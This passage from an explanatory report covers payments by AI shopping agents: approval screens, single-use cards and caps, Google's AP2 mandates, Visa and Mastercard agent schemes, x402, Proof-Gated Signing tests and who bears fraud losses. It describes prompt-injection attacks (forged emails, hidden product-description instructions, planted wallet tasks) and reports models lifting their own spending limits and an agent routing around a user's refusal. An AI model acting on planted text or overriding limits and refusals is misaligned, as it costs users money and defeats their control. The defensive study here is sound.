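| Purpose | One room in Lisbon, with the dates and the hotel's name | The user's request and the chosen listing |
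| Source | "These payment details came from an email received today" | The software's record of what the agent read |
| Refund | Whether the user can cancel, and until when | The booking terms |

The warning and the source matter most here, since the amount and purpose are what the user expects. The approval request should show them first, but leave them out for ordinary payments so that users don't learn to skip them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests reserving stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are difficult to reverse. A bank transfer to a new payee would qualify, but booking a room with free cancellation might not.

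Ordinary software should fill in these items from its own records. If the model writes them, a fraudster who has misled the model can influence what the user reads, as in the Princeton experiments where the request already contained the attacker's address. The agent may add an explanation, but the screen should label it as the agent's and show it separately from the facts.

The user also needs an option besides accepting or refusing. A "check first" button could hold the payment and show the phone number from the original listing, not the one in the email. The fake hotel's account would match its own listing, so the approval request would need outside evidence, such as how long the hotel has appeared on an independent booking site. If there is no such evidence, the request should state that nobody has verified the hotel.

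Finally, a refusal has to cover more than one tool call. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If the Lisbon user rejects the payee, the software should block payments to that account by any method until the user changes the decision.

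## How can payment methods limit what an agent can lose?

A payment method can limit how much an agent spends, whom it pays and how long it can keep paying. These limits hold even if a fraudster has deceived the model, because a bank, card company or wallet enforces them. They protect well against stolen card details and overcharging, but much less against a fraudster whom the user has agreed to pay.

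Agents' purchases are large enough for losses to matter. Meta said in October 2026 that shopping was the most common use of Muse so far and that purchases averaged more than $200, according to Birch's *Trust Me, I’m an Agent* (2026).

### Four ways to pay

The simplest arrangement is a stored card number, which the agent types into a checkout as the card's owner would. For a single-use card, the issuer creates a number for one purchase and limits it to that purchase's amount. A payment token, which is different from an access token, is a substitute for the card number that the card network provides and that works for only one agent. A prepaid card or cryptocurrency wallet holds only the money its owner has put into it.

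| Payment method | What a thief can take | Can the payment be reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored card number | Anything up to the card's limit, at most online shops, until the bank replaces the card | Often, through a dispute with the card company |
| Single-use card | One payment, up to the card's limit | Often, in the same way |
| Token tied to the agent | Nothing with a copied token, but anything within its limits by deceiving the agent | Often, if it stands for an ordinary card |
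| Prepaid card or cryptocurrency wallet | The whole balance | Sometimes for a prepaid card, normally not for cryptocurrency |

As with access tokens, a deceived agent can misuse a payment token even if a thief couldn't use it, so payments still need limits on the amount and the payee.

A user may not get a card payment back, because a dispute can fail. A user can usually recover a cryptocurrency payment only if the recipient chooses to return it, as the attacker did with most of the money in the Grok theft.

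### How Muse pays

According to Stripe, Muse can pay through Stripe's wallet, Link, in two ways. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link directly, Muse uses the payment method the user has saved. At other businesses, Link issues a single-use card for the approved purchase. In both cases the user approves the total in the chat, and Muse never sees the underlying payment details. The service is for US consumers.

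Only the second arrangement gives the business a card number that stops working after one purchase. At a business that accepts Link, the user relies on Stripe to charge no more than the approved total.

Suppose the forged email about the Lisbon hotel sends Muse to a fraudulent payment page. Muse asks the user to approve €400, which is the right total. If the user accepts, Link issues a card for €400 and the fraudster collects the money. The fraudster can't charge the card again or learn the user's real card number. The fraudster also needs a way to accept card payments, which takes more effort than giving out a bank account number.

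### The greatest possible loss

With a single-use card, the greatest loss is the card's limit. With a daily cap, it depends on how quickly someone notices the fraud:

Greatest loss = daily cap × days before someone stops the payments

| Arrangement | Greatest loss |
|---|---|
| Stored card with €3,000 of unused credit | €3,000 |
| Single-use card for the hotel | €400 |
| Cap of €50 a day, fraud noticed after three days | 3 × €50 = €150 |
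| Cap of €50 a day, fraud noticed after 30 days | 30 × €50 = €1,500 |

The calculation includes three daily allowances. If the cap resets at midnight, a fraud that starts late one evening and lasts 72 hours could use four, for a loss of €200.

The €50 cap seems safer than the single-use card and suits an agent that buys groceries or small pieces of data, but it would also block the hotel booking. To pay for the room, the user would have to raise the cap, and the agent might ask for this just after reading the fraudster's email. The agent must not be able to raise the cap itself, since most of the leading models tested at Cornell Tech and Yale lifted their own spending limits.

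The loss on a single-use card also can't grow. Under the daily cap, the loss reaches €400 after eight days, and people may take longer to notice a series of €50 charges than a single large one. But the €400 limit applies to each card. An agent that could obtain five cards without asking could lose €2,000, so the issuer needs to either require the user's approval for each card or limit the total.

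### When the approved seller is the fraudster

A €400 card limit stops a real hotel from charging €460 for a room, but a fake hotel can still charge €400 for a room that doesn't exist. The user has approved the price and the seller, so the card allows the payment and the fraudster receives the full amount.

Restricting the card to one seller doesn't help against the fake hotel either, because the hotel is that seller. It does help against the forged email if the issuer applies the restriction before the email arrives and takes the seller's identity from the original listing. If the agent requests the card after reading the email, it may name the fraudster as the seller.

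The user needs evidence about the hotel, or a way to pay later. A booking site that holds the money until check-in would give the user time to discover the fraud. Paying on arrival would also help, although the fake hotel might then demand a deposit.

The card's limit also has to leave room for a genuine tourist tax, but a limit of €440 would let a dishonest hotel take an extra €40.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

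Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to show shops and banks what a user asked an agent to buy, which card limits don't do. Its main component is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer keeps one key secret and signs with it. Anyone can use the other, the public key, to check that the signature came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed the document since.

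The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the seller. A Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. If the user is present, the Lisbon booking works like this:

1. The agent chooses a room. The hotel's software creates a checkout with the details and the price, and signs it.
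2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", such as a screen in the user's wallet app. Ordinary software must run this screen, not a language model.
3. The screen shows the user the purchase and the payment, and confirms the user's identity, for example with a fingerprint. It then signs both mandates with the user's key.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the user's wallet. The wallet checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
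5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel. The hotel checks that the mandate matches the checkout it signed, then requests the payment.
6. The hotel's payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate belongs to the same checkout. The processor and the hotel each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from the checkout's contents. Changing the price by a cent would produce a different hash, so a thief who stole the Payment Mandate couldn't use it for another purchase. UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, also requires the Checkout Mandate to include the hotel's signature, so the signature on the mandate covers the hotel's signature too.

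The user can also leave before the agent has found a room, by first signing "open" mandates that set limits such as a maximum price, a list of acceptable sellers and an expiry time. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable room, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The hotel and the payment companies check that the purchase is within the user's limits. In a sample from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user allows the agent to spend up to $200 on a particular pair of trainers within one hour.

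| What is signed | Who signs | What the signature proves |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The seller | The seller offered these goods at this price |
| Closed mandates, user present | The user, through the trusted surface | The user approved this purchase and this payment |
| Open mandates | The user, through the trusted surface | The user approved these limits |
| Closed mandates, user absent | The agent | The agent named in the open mandates chose this purchase |
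| Receipts | The seller and its payment processor | They accepted or rejected the mandates |

In one version of the protocol, the agent's maker signs in place of the user. The signature then proves only that the maker says the user approved, so the seller has to trust the maker.

AP2 would stop the forged-email fraud if the user had signed an open mandate with the real hotel as the only allowed payee. A deceived agent could request a payment to the fraudster, but the wallet would refuse it. However, the agent must search the web before it can name the hotel, and a fraudster can influence it during that search. The agent also drafts the mandates, so the user has to spot any problems on the trusted surface. The protocol doesn't verify that a hotel with a valid signature has any rooms.

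A deceived agent might also use one open €400 mandate at three hotels and spend €1,200. AP2 requires the agent's software to wait for a rejection before using a mandate again. Wallets and payment companies may refuse a second use, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Requiring them to refuse would be safer, because a fraudster who has deceived the agent may not have deceived the wallet.

AP2 is still under development. In April 2026 Google handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on agent payments, which is starting from contributions by Google and Mastercard.

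### Manipulating the agent before anyone signs

AP2's documentation assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a possible attacker. Signatures protect a purchase after the user approves it, but the agent may have made a bad choice before that.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested this in January. They built a shopping system with four Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, which represented the shopper, the seller, the seller's payment processor and the wallet. The system followed an earlier version of AP2, with separate mandates for the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. In every trial, the user wanted basketball shoes for outdoor use.

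In one attack, a dishonest seller hid instructions in a product description to make the agent rank that product first. The attack worked in all ten trials, and no irrelevant product came first in ten trials without it. The mandates remained valid because nobody had altered them.

In the other attack, a dishonest user asked the system for other customers' data. The system revealed another customer's data in two of ten trials and partly attempted to do so in three more. The wallet's agent had accepted the user's claim to be somebody else. Ordinary software could have prevented this by checking the user's identity before every request.

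The researchers counted the first attack as successful if the product topped the ranking, whether or not anyone bought it. The user still had to approve the cart and might have noticed the wrong brand. The ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted in only six of the ten trials. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the instructions may have made less difference.

The samples are small, the researchers wrote the attacks by hand, and newer models have replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the success rates don't apply to current products. The main finding doesn't depend on those rates, because a signature can't show why an agent recommended a product. In the Lisbon booking, a hotel could use the same method to move itself to the top of the list, and the user would then sign a valid mandate for a worse room.

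### How merchants recognise a customer's agent

Merchants need to know whether an agent is safe to sell to. Fraudsters use bots to test stolen passwords and card numbers, and Visa's *From bot to buyer* reports that malicious bot transactions rose 25 percent in six months. Many shops try to block bots, but Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* notes that their filters can also block a customer's agent.

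Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets approved agents identify themselves to shops by adding a digital signature to each request. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop's software reconstructs the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. A bot impersonating an approved agent can't produce a valid signature because it doesn't have that agent's secret key. A signature copied from a different request also fails because the signed text doesn't match.

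Mastercard's Agent Pay builds the check into the payment by allowing only registered agents to make purchases, using payment tokens instead of card numbers. A related framework, Verifiable Intent, is meant to link each action to the customer's explicit permission, much like AP2's mandates.

| What the merchant receives | What the merchant can conclude |
|---|---|
| No signature | The visitor may be a malicious bot or a customer's unregistered agent |
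| A valid agent signature | The request came from an approved agent, and nobody changed it |
| A payment token tied to that agent | The agent may use this payment method |
| A valid mandate | The user approved this purchase, or limits that include it |

A merchant can't learn from any of these whether somebody deceived the agent. An agent's signature also doesn't show that its user is honest. A fraudster could add a stolen card to an account with a reputable agent, and every purchase request would carry a genuine signature. Merchants still need their usual checks for stolen cards. They also have to decide what to do about unregistered agents. If they block all of them, people who run OpenClaw at home may be unable to buy anything with it.

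Birch, who welcomes both schemes, points out that registration with a card network is not legal proof of whom an agent represents. He argues that agents should check merchants in return, and expects them to be much less likely than people to overlook a misspelled web address. That may become true, but the scam websites in ScamWorld deceived each model tested in some of its runs.

Both networks have moved beyond demonstrations. Visa announced live purchases by agents in Europe in July 2026, with more than 30 banks and merchants, and Mastercard says that all its European card issuers can now support Agent Pay. But ways of recognising agents are still partly being tested. In November, Visa began working with more than 50 companies in the Asia-Pacific region on questions including how to identify a trustworthy agent, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大*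 (2026).

Few purchases go through agents so far. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told analysts in October that it was "still very early" in terms of consumer numbers (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). In research that Mastercard cited in July, agents accounted for 0.4 percent of online purchases by number and 0.2 percent by value.

The companies also have not yet agreed on common rules. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is drafting a framework that would let banks, merchants and card networks see what a customer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Until such a framework is in use, the small hotel in Lisbon may not recognise a signed agent, and the agent will probably have to pay like any other visitor.

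### Small automatic payments with x402

Card payments are a poor fit for purchases that cost less than a cent, because the fees would exceed the price. x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets software pay for such purchases automatically. It takes its name from 402, the web's long-unused code for "payment required":

1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a weather forecast.
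2. The website replies with code 402, a price and payment instructions.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached. The website checks the payment and sends the forecast.

An agent paying through x402 needs no account with the website, and no person has to approve each payment. AP2's documentation includes a sample in which an agent pays this way while its user is away, so a user's signed limits can also cover x402 payments.

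The most an agent can lose is its wallet's balance, unless the wallet enforces a lower limit. A balance of $20 would cover about 2,850 payments at $0.007, the median in the records behind *Agentic Commerce Bench*, so a user can keep the balance small without interrupting the agent's work. But if the wallet refills automatically from a bank account, a dishonest seller can keep charging after the first $20 is gone, unless the refills have their own cap.

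### Checking each transaction against fixed rules

Because nobody can normally reverse a cryptocurrency payment, checks have to come before or during the transaction. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, describes software that stands between an agent and the key to its wallet. The agent can propose transactions but can't sign them. For each proposal, the software does the following:

1. It tries out the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records what the wallet would gain and lose.
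2. It refuses the transaction if the result breaks a rule. The rules forbid payments to unapproved personal wallets, for example, and transactions that lose more than 3 percent of the traded value plus $25. They also limit the total loss in a session to $5,000.
3. It adds conditions to the transaction, such as the smallest amount that the wallet must receive. A mathematical solver proves that any result meeting these conditions also obeys the value rules, even if market prices move by up to half a percent.
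4. It signs the transaction. The wallet then cancels the whole transaction if the actual result fails any of the conditions.

The conditions are needed because an attacker can change the outcome after the agent checks it. If the Lisbon hotel quoted €400 during the check and then charged €900, the check would not stop the payment, but the added conditions would make the wallet cancel it.

Ghosh compared several defences in 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful:

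| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Honest scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved destinations and actions | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Trial run and rules, without the added conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% |

Proof-Gated Signing kept the attacker from gaining anything in all 50 scenarios where the attacker changed something between the check and the transaction, while the version without added conditions stopped none of these attacks. Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review proposals in part of the test, and it prevented 58.3 percent of the attacks. When it was also shown the results of the trial run, it approved all five attacks in which the attacker made the change after that run, up from two, because the results looked harmless.

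In all nine failures of Proof-Gated Signing, the attacker slowly drained funds by repeating exchanges that each lost about 1.8 percent, which the rules allowed. The session budget kept losses below $4,800, compared with as much as $10,800 without protection. However, the budget resets with each new session, just as a daily cap resets each day.

Ghosh's test is mainly useful for showing which kinds of attack each defence can stop. Ghosh designed both the defence and the attacks, and the test used simplified markets, so 93.6 percent is not an estimate of how well the defence would work against real criminals.

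In a further 20 episodes, Claude models operated the wallet themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions. Eight of these 12 attacks failed because the model ignored the instructions or declined the task:

| Attack | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| False invoice | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Fake currency exchange | Ignored it | Ignored it |
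| Invented fee | Completed the task without paying the fee | Declined the whole task |
| False giveaway that empties the wallet | Declined | Tried to comply, but another safety filter stopped it |
| Request to hand over ownership | Declined | Tried to comply, but another safety filter stopped it |
| Fake bridge | Proposed the payment | Proposed the payment |

A bridge is a service that accepts cryptocurrency on one blockchain and pays it out on another. Both models accepted a fake bridge as genuine, and only the outer check stopped the payment. A simple list of approved destinations also refused the payment, so the solver wasn't essential. In the scripted version of this attack, the Claude reviewer approved the payment every time. There were few episodes, and part of the evidence comes from the agents' own reports. The models also knew they were working in a research environment, which may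 have made them more careful.

The software refused the transaction because money would leave the wallet and nothing would come back immediately, not because it identified the bridge as fake. A genuine bridge works the same way. So does a hotel booking, since €400 leaves the wallet in December for a room in March. The rules would block the fake Lisbon hotel, but they would also block real hotels until the user added them to the approved list.

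## Who bears the loss when an agent pays a fraudster?

The user may well bear the loss, because banks tend to treat an agent's payments as the user's own. Liability depends first on whether the payment was authorised, meaning it legally counts as made with the account holder's consent. A payment can be authorised even if a fraudster induced it. A bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment, but it has to refund an authorised one only under narrower rules, such as those for purchases that never arrive.

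This distinction is less clear with an agent because the user gives it access to an account without agreeing to every payment. The Lisbon user connected a card and asked for a €400 room. If the forged email leads the agent to pay a fraudster, the bank can argue that the user let the agent spend €400 on a hotel, while the user can argue that this permission covered only the real hotel.

No reported court decision or regulator's ruling in the US, the UK or the EU settles who bears the loss when an AI agent pays a fraudster. The law firm Ashurst notes that EU and UK payment rules recognise commercial agents who act for a payer, but weren't designed for AI in that role. For now, lawyers have to apply rules written for people who lend out their cards or fall for scams.

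### The rules in December 2026

In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) covers debit cards and other electronic payments from bank accounts. A payment is unauthorised if another person makes it "without actual authority" and the consumer gains nothing from it. But if the consumer gave someone the card, code or other means of access, that person's payments count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. If a man lends his debit card to a friend for groceries and the friend buys a television, the bank doesn't have to refund him.

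It is unclear whether this exception covers an AI agent. The regulation that implements the act defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. But a bank could argue that the user gave access to Meta or OpenAI, which are organisations, or that an agent is just a tool users use to make their own payments.

For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act (TILA) limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. That limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which again favours the bank. However, cardholders can also dispute charges for goods or services they didn't receive as agreed, even if they authorised the payment.

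*The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025) explains that both laws and the card networks' own protections generally exclude payments by someone the consumer authorised to use the card. The consumer has to seek the money from that person instead. That makes sense when the person is a friend, but an AI agent has no money, so the user would have to pursue the company behind it.

UK law requires the customer's explicit consent to a payment, according to Payment Expert (2026). Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse most consumers who consented to a bank transfer because a fraudster deceived them. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). In the first ten months, victims got back 88 percent of the money lost to scams the rules cover, according to the FCA and PSR, the UK's financial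 and payments regulators. The rules don't apply to card payments or transfers abroad.

Under the EU's current law, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. PSD2 gives no general right to a refund of an authorised payment to a fraudster.

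HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, notes that the EU had recently reached provisional agreement on a replacement directive and regulation. These would require refunds for people deceived by someone posing as their bank, but not by someone posing as a hotel.

Users who pay in cryptocurrency have the least protection. Quick and colleagues point out that the EFTA doesn't define which "funds" it covers and that only a few courts have addressed the question. HM Treasury states that the UK doesn't yet regulate payments in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. It plans to regulate payments in some of them.

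### Three ways to lose €400

Suppose first that the forged email sends the agent to a fraudulent payment page. The user's best argument is that consent to pay one hotel isn't consent to pay somebody else. PSD2 seems to support this argument more than the US laws do, because it focuses on consent to the payment and has no exception like the EFTA's for people the user has given access to the account.

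The argument is much weaker if the user approved the payment. A user who approved a €400 payment in Muse or ChatGPT Wallet has consented to it in the ordinary sense, especially if the screen named the fraudster's account. An approval request that fails to stop a fraud may therefore make the money harder to recover.

The user could have a stronger claim if the agent leaks a debit card number and the fraudster uses it than if the agent makes a single €400 payment itself, even though the leak exposes the whole account. Under the official commentary on the EFTA regulation, a payment is unauthorised if the person making it obtained the means of access from the consumer through fraud. A court would probably treat a number obtained from the consumer's agent the same way.

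The fake hotel is a harder case for the user. The agent did what the user asked, so the payment was probably authorised. With a US credit card, the user can still dispute the charge because nobody provided a room. But under TILA, a cardholder normally has 60 days after the first statement showing the charge, so somebody who pays in December and discovers the fraud on arrival in late March may be too late. Card networks' own rules often allow longer.

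The UK's reimbursement rules were made for frauds like this one, but they apply when a fraudster deceives a consumer. If only the agent saw the fake hotel's website, a bank could argue that nobody deceived its customer. It would be strange if that argument succeeded, since the user loses just as much money to the same lie, but the question is unsettled. The rules would not cover a transfer to a Portuguese account anyway.

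Finally, the agent might book the right hotel for April instead of March. The UK reimbursement rules don't apply because there is no fraudster, and the hotel has done nothing wrong. According to Quick and colleagues, many people in the payments industry would treat this like a human assistant's error, so the hotel and the payment companies would owe nothing, and the user and the agent's provider would settle the loss between themselves. The user has a better claim if the agent broke a clear limit, for example by paying €4,000 for a €400 room.

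| What happened | US debit card | US credit card | UK bank transfer | EU (PSD2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forged email redirected the agent | Unsettled, and the access exception helps the bank | Unsettled, but the user can dispute the missing room | Unsettled | Unsettled, and depends on what the user consented to |
| The agent paid a fake hotel | Probably authorised, though network rules may allow a dispute | Probably authorised, but the user can dispute the missing room | Refund likely within the UK, if deceiving the agent counts | Probably authorised, with no general right to a refund |
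| The agent booked the wrong month | Probably the user's loss | Probably the user's loss | No refund under the fraud rules | Probably the user's loss |

Some companies go further than the law requires. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

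Several of the largest US banks, by contrast, have recently tightened their terms, Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna*. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force since November 24, lets the bank treat requests from a customer's AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. It also lets the bank block some tools.

The EFTA limits such terms because consumers can't sign away the rights it grants. If a court decides that a payment by a redirected agent is unauthorised, a bank can't use its contract to avoid the refund. Until a court does, a bank can cite the terms to refuse a refund, and few people would sue over €400. California is examining whether banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

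UK regulators are also still working out their position. In its consultation, HM Treasury asks how the rules on consent, authentication and liability should change for payments by agents, according to Linklaters. In November, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told firms to consider whether to accept such payments at all and what liabilities would follow (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

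### The problem of proof

Even with a clear rule on liability, the parties would still argue about what happened. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the payment company's records show the charge, and the agent company's records show the instruction not to buy. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to that instruction.

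This can happen if the user connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier. The shop's software accepts the order because the access token is valid, and the agent company never sends the shop the restriction against buying.

In the Lisbon fraud, the bank sees a €400 payment to a new payee. The real hotel knows only that it received a question about late arrival and no payment. The forged email and the user's request, which would decide the case, are in the agent company's records.

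In the US, a bank that refuses to refund a debit payment has to prove that the payment was authorised. Under the EU's PSD2, a record that somebody used the card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove this. But both rules are based on the assumption that the bank holds the useful evidence. A bank without the agent's records may cite the user's decision to connect the agent as evidence of authorisation, and the user will struggle to rebut this without those records.

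Signed mandates, such as those in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, would help by recording the limits the user approved, but they might leave out other things the user asked for. A mandate for "one hotel room in Lisbon, up to €400" doesn't show that the user wanted a particular hotel, or wanted the agent to check the late arrival before paying. Luitel adds that the protocol doesn't determine who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records or how anyone can retrieve them.

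Luitel proposes giving every task a random reference number that appears in each company's records. Before the agent starts, its provider would turn the user's request into precise limits, show them to the user for approval and sign them together with the number. The shop would check the limits before accepting an order. An investigator could later use the number to match the companies' records. The number should be short-lived, because companies could otherwise use it to track people.

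The most useful record of a disputed payment would also include what the agent read. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) recommends that providers keep the instruction, the permissions, the information the agent relied on, any warning signs and the reason it did or didn't ask for confirmation. The law firm acknowledges that such logs can reveal a lot about a person's habits and finances. A log of the Lisbon booking would contain parts of the user's mailbox and calendar, so keeping it for years in case of a dispute would leave another copy of that private data for criminals to steal.

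### The banks' principles and the AI AGENT Act

On September 22, 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia published principles for purchases by agents. The banks want each transaction to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority they gave, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026).

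The banks also plan to talk to policymakers about proposals to tell merchants and banks when an agent is involved, make agents' decisions more transparent, and better protect customers' data. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) quotes the banks' warning that customers "are not sure whether they will be protected". The report also warned that agents might steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection.

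These are sensible proposals, and the audit record would provide much of the missing evidence. They also suit the banks, which could more easily show that the agent or its maker was at fault. None of the proposals in the newspaper's account commits the banks to refunding anyone. The banks are joining a process that others have already begun. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that payment and financial technology companies were already moving ahead.

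Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) in the US Senate on July 21, 2026. According to Luitel, the bill defines a "custodial user agent" as one that may act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. It would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of their actions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or develop technical standards for proving that a user gave an agent authority.

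Luitel's main criticism is that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence linking different companies' records. Even if an agent company kept excellent logs of the Lisbon booking, the bank might not be able to match them to the payment. The bill hadn't become law when Luitel wrote about it in August. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

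NIST has been working on agents' identity and permissions separately, but its draft paper from February proposes starting with agents inside organisations and leaving consumer agents that deal with outside companies until later.

### What agent companies promise

Agent companies' contracts offer little compensation. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 both limited the company's liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Those terms applied to business customers, so they don't determine what a Muse or dots user could claim. Under a similar limit, someone on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240, while someone on a free plan could recover nothing.

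A liability cap based on fees makes sense for a chatbot that gives a bad answer, because the harm is usually related to what the customer uses it for. It makes less sense for an agent with a payment card, because the possible loss depends on the card's limit.

Courts may not uphold every such clause, particularly against consumers, but other routes to compensation are uncertain too. Quick and colleagues note that US product liability law for software is still developing, and that it is unclear how responsibility is divided between a model's developer and a company that builds an agent with it. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, cover software but not purely financial losses, such as €400 sent to a fraudster.

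Financial regulation could matter more. The FCA has said that a company can't avoid needing authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, and payment services are among the activities that may require it. If an agent's maker became a regulated payment firm, it would find it harder to disclaim responsibility for what its agent did. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard writes that firms authorised to initiate payments from customers' bank accounts would remain responsible for the actions of their systems, including AI.

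### Who should bear the loss?

A common principle in law and economics is to put a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the fraud.

Users can easily give clear instructions, set spending limits and read the payee's name. If they always got a full refund, some would stop taking these precautions, and a few would make false claims. But users can't see hidden text in an email or test how well a model resists it, and most people miss bad requests among the many they approve. Making them pay for every loss would mostly punish them for mistakes they couldn't have noticed.

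The fraudster's bank knows whether an account is new and whether other victims have complained about it, which neither the user nor the agent can see. UK firms may delay some transfers for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Refunds don't seem to have led to a surge in claims in the UK, where the FCA and PSR counted about 15 percent fewer between October 2024 and June 2025 than in a similar period a year earlier. But the fall may have had other causes, and people were making those payments themselves. Freshfields warns that agents' speed and scale could make the total cost to payment firms significant.

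A bank that has to pay for mistakes it can't see may also refuse to deal with agents. Merchants have the same incentive, because when a consumer disputes an online card payment as unauthorised, card network rules generally put the loss on the merchant's bank, which passes it on to the merchant. Quick and colleagues report that some people in the industry therefore expect merchants to block agents. Some have suggested sparing merchants this liability if agent companies tell users that they are giving up some rights to dispute payments. Few users would read such a notice, and those who did would find it hard to estimate what they were giving up.

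The case for making honest merchants bear these losses is weak, because the real Lisbon hotel can't stop an agent from paying somebody else, though it could have protected its mailbox better. A fake hotel should pay, but its owner will have disappeared. The best substitute is the company that let the fake hotel accept card payments, since it could have checked whether the hotel existed.

Developers are in the best position to prevent an agent from being redirected. They choose the model, the checks and the default permissions, and one improvement protects every user. They also hold the records. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose users book a million rooms at €400 each through agents, and a forged email diverts one payment in 1,000, for a total loss of €400,000:

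| Precaution | Total cost | Loss prevented | Cost per euro saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users spend 4 cents' worth of time on each payment and catch 13.6% of frauds | €40,000 | €54,400 | €0.74 |
| Software compares each payee with the original listing for 5 cents and catches half | €50,000 | €200,000 | €0.25 |

The figures for the software are invented, and the users' catch rate comes from the programming test described earlier. Both precautions are worth taking, but under these assumptions the developer's check is about three times as cost-effective. The developer's check would not, however, prevent any of the loss from the fake hotel.

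Full liability for developers has drawbacks too. Ashfords argues that holding providers responsible for every unexpected outcome could make useful automation uneconomic. It could also favour large companies that can absorb losses. When somebody runs OpenClaw at home, there is nobody to sue. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, is among those calling for technology companies to take more responsibility, and its members would save money if others paid.

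It would probably be fairest for a payment firm to refund the user quickly and then recover the money from whoever failed to prevent the fraud. Card networks already do something like this for unauthorised payments, so it wouldn't require a new system. The developer would repay the firm if planted text had redirected its agent, and the fraudster's bank would contribute if it had ignored warning signs about the account. Users could bear a small fixed share, as under PSD2, to give them a reason to be careful. Contracts are a better way to handle an agent's mistakes when no fraud is involved, because only the user and the developer could have prevented them.

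This arrangement would depend on the audit records that the six banks want. Without them, the firm that refunds the user couldn't show who else was at fault and would have good reason to resist.

### Insurance for agents

Insurance could pay users without waiting for courts to decide who is liable. One proposal is the Agentic Risk Standard, from researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller companies. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the standard's three layers of protection. A third party holds the agent's fee in escrow until somebody verifies the work. Providers deposit collateral before they can access users' funds. For riskier tasks, an underwriter charges a premium and promises to reimburse the user if the agent fails.

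Holding the agent's fee in escrow would do little to protect the €400 that the Lisbon user is worried about. The underwriter would have to cover that loss. If one such payment in 1,000 went to a fraudster, the premium would need to be at least 40 cents, and if one in 100 did, at least €4. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and the researchers acknowledge that pricing the risk is the main difficulty.

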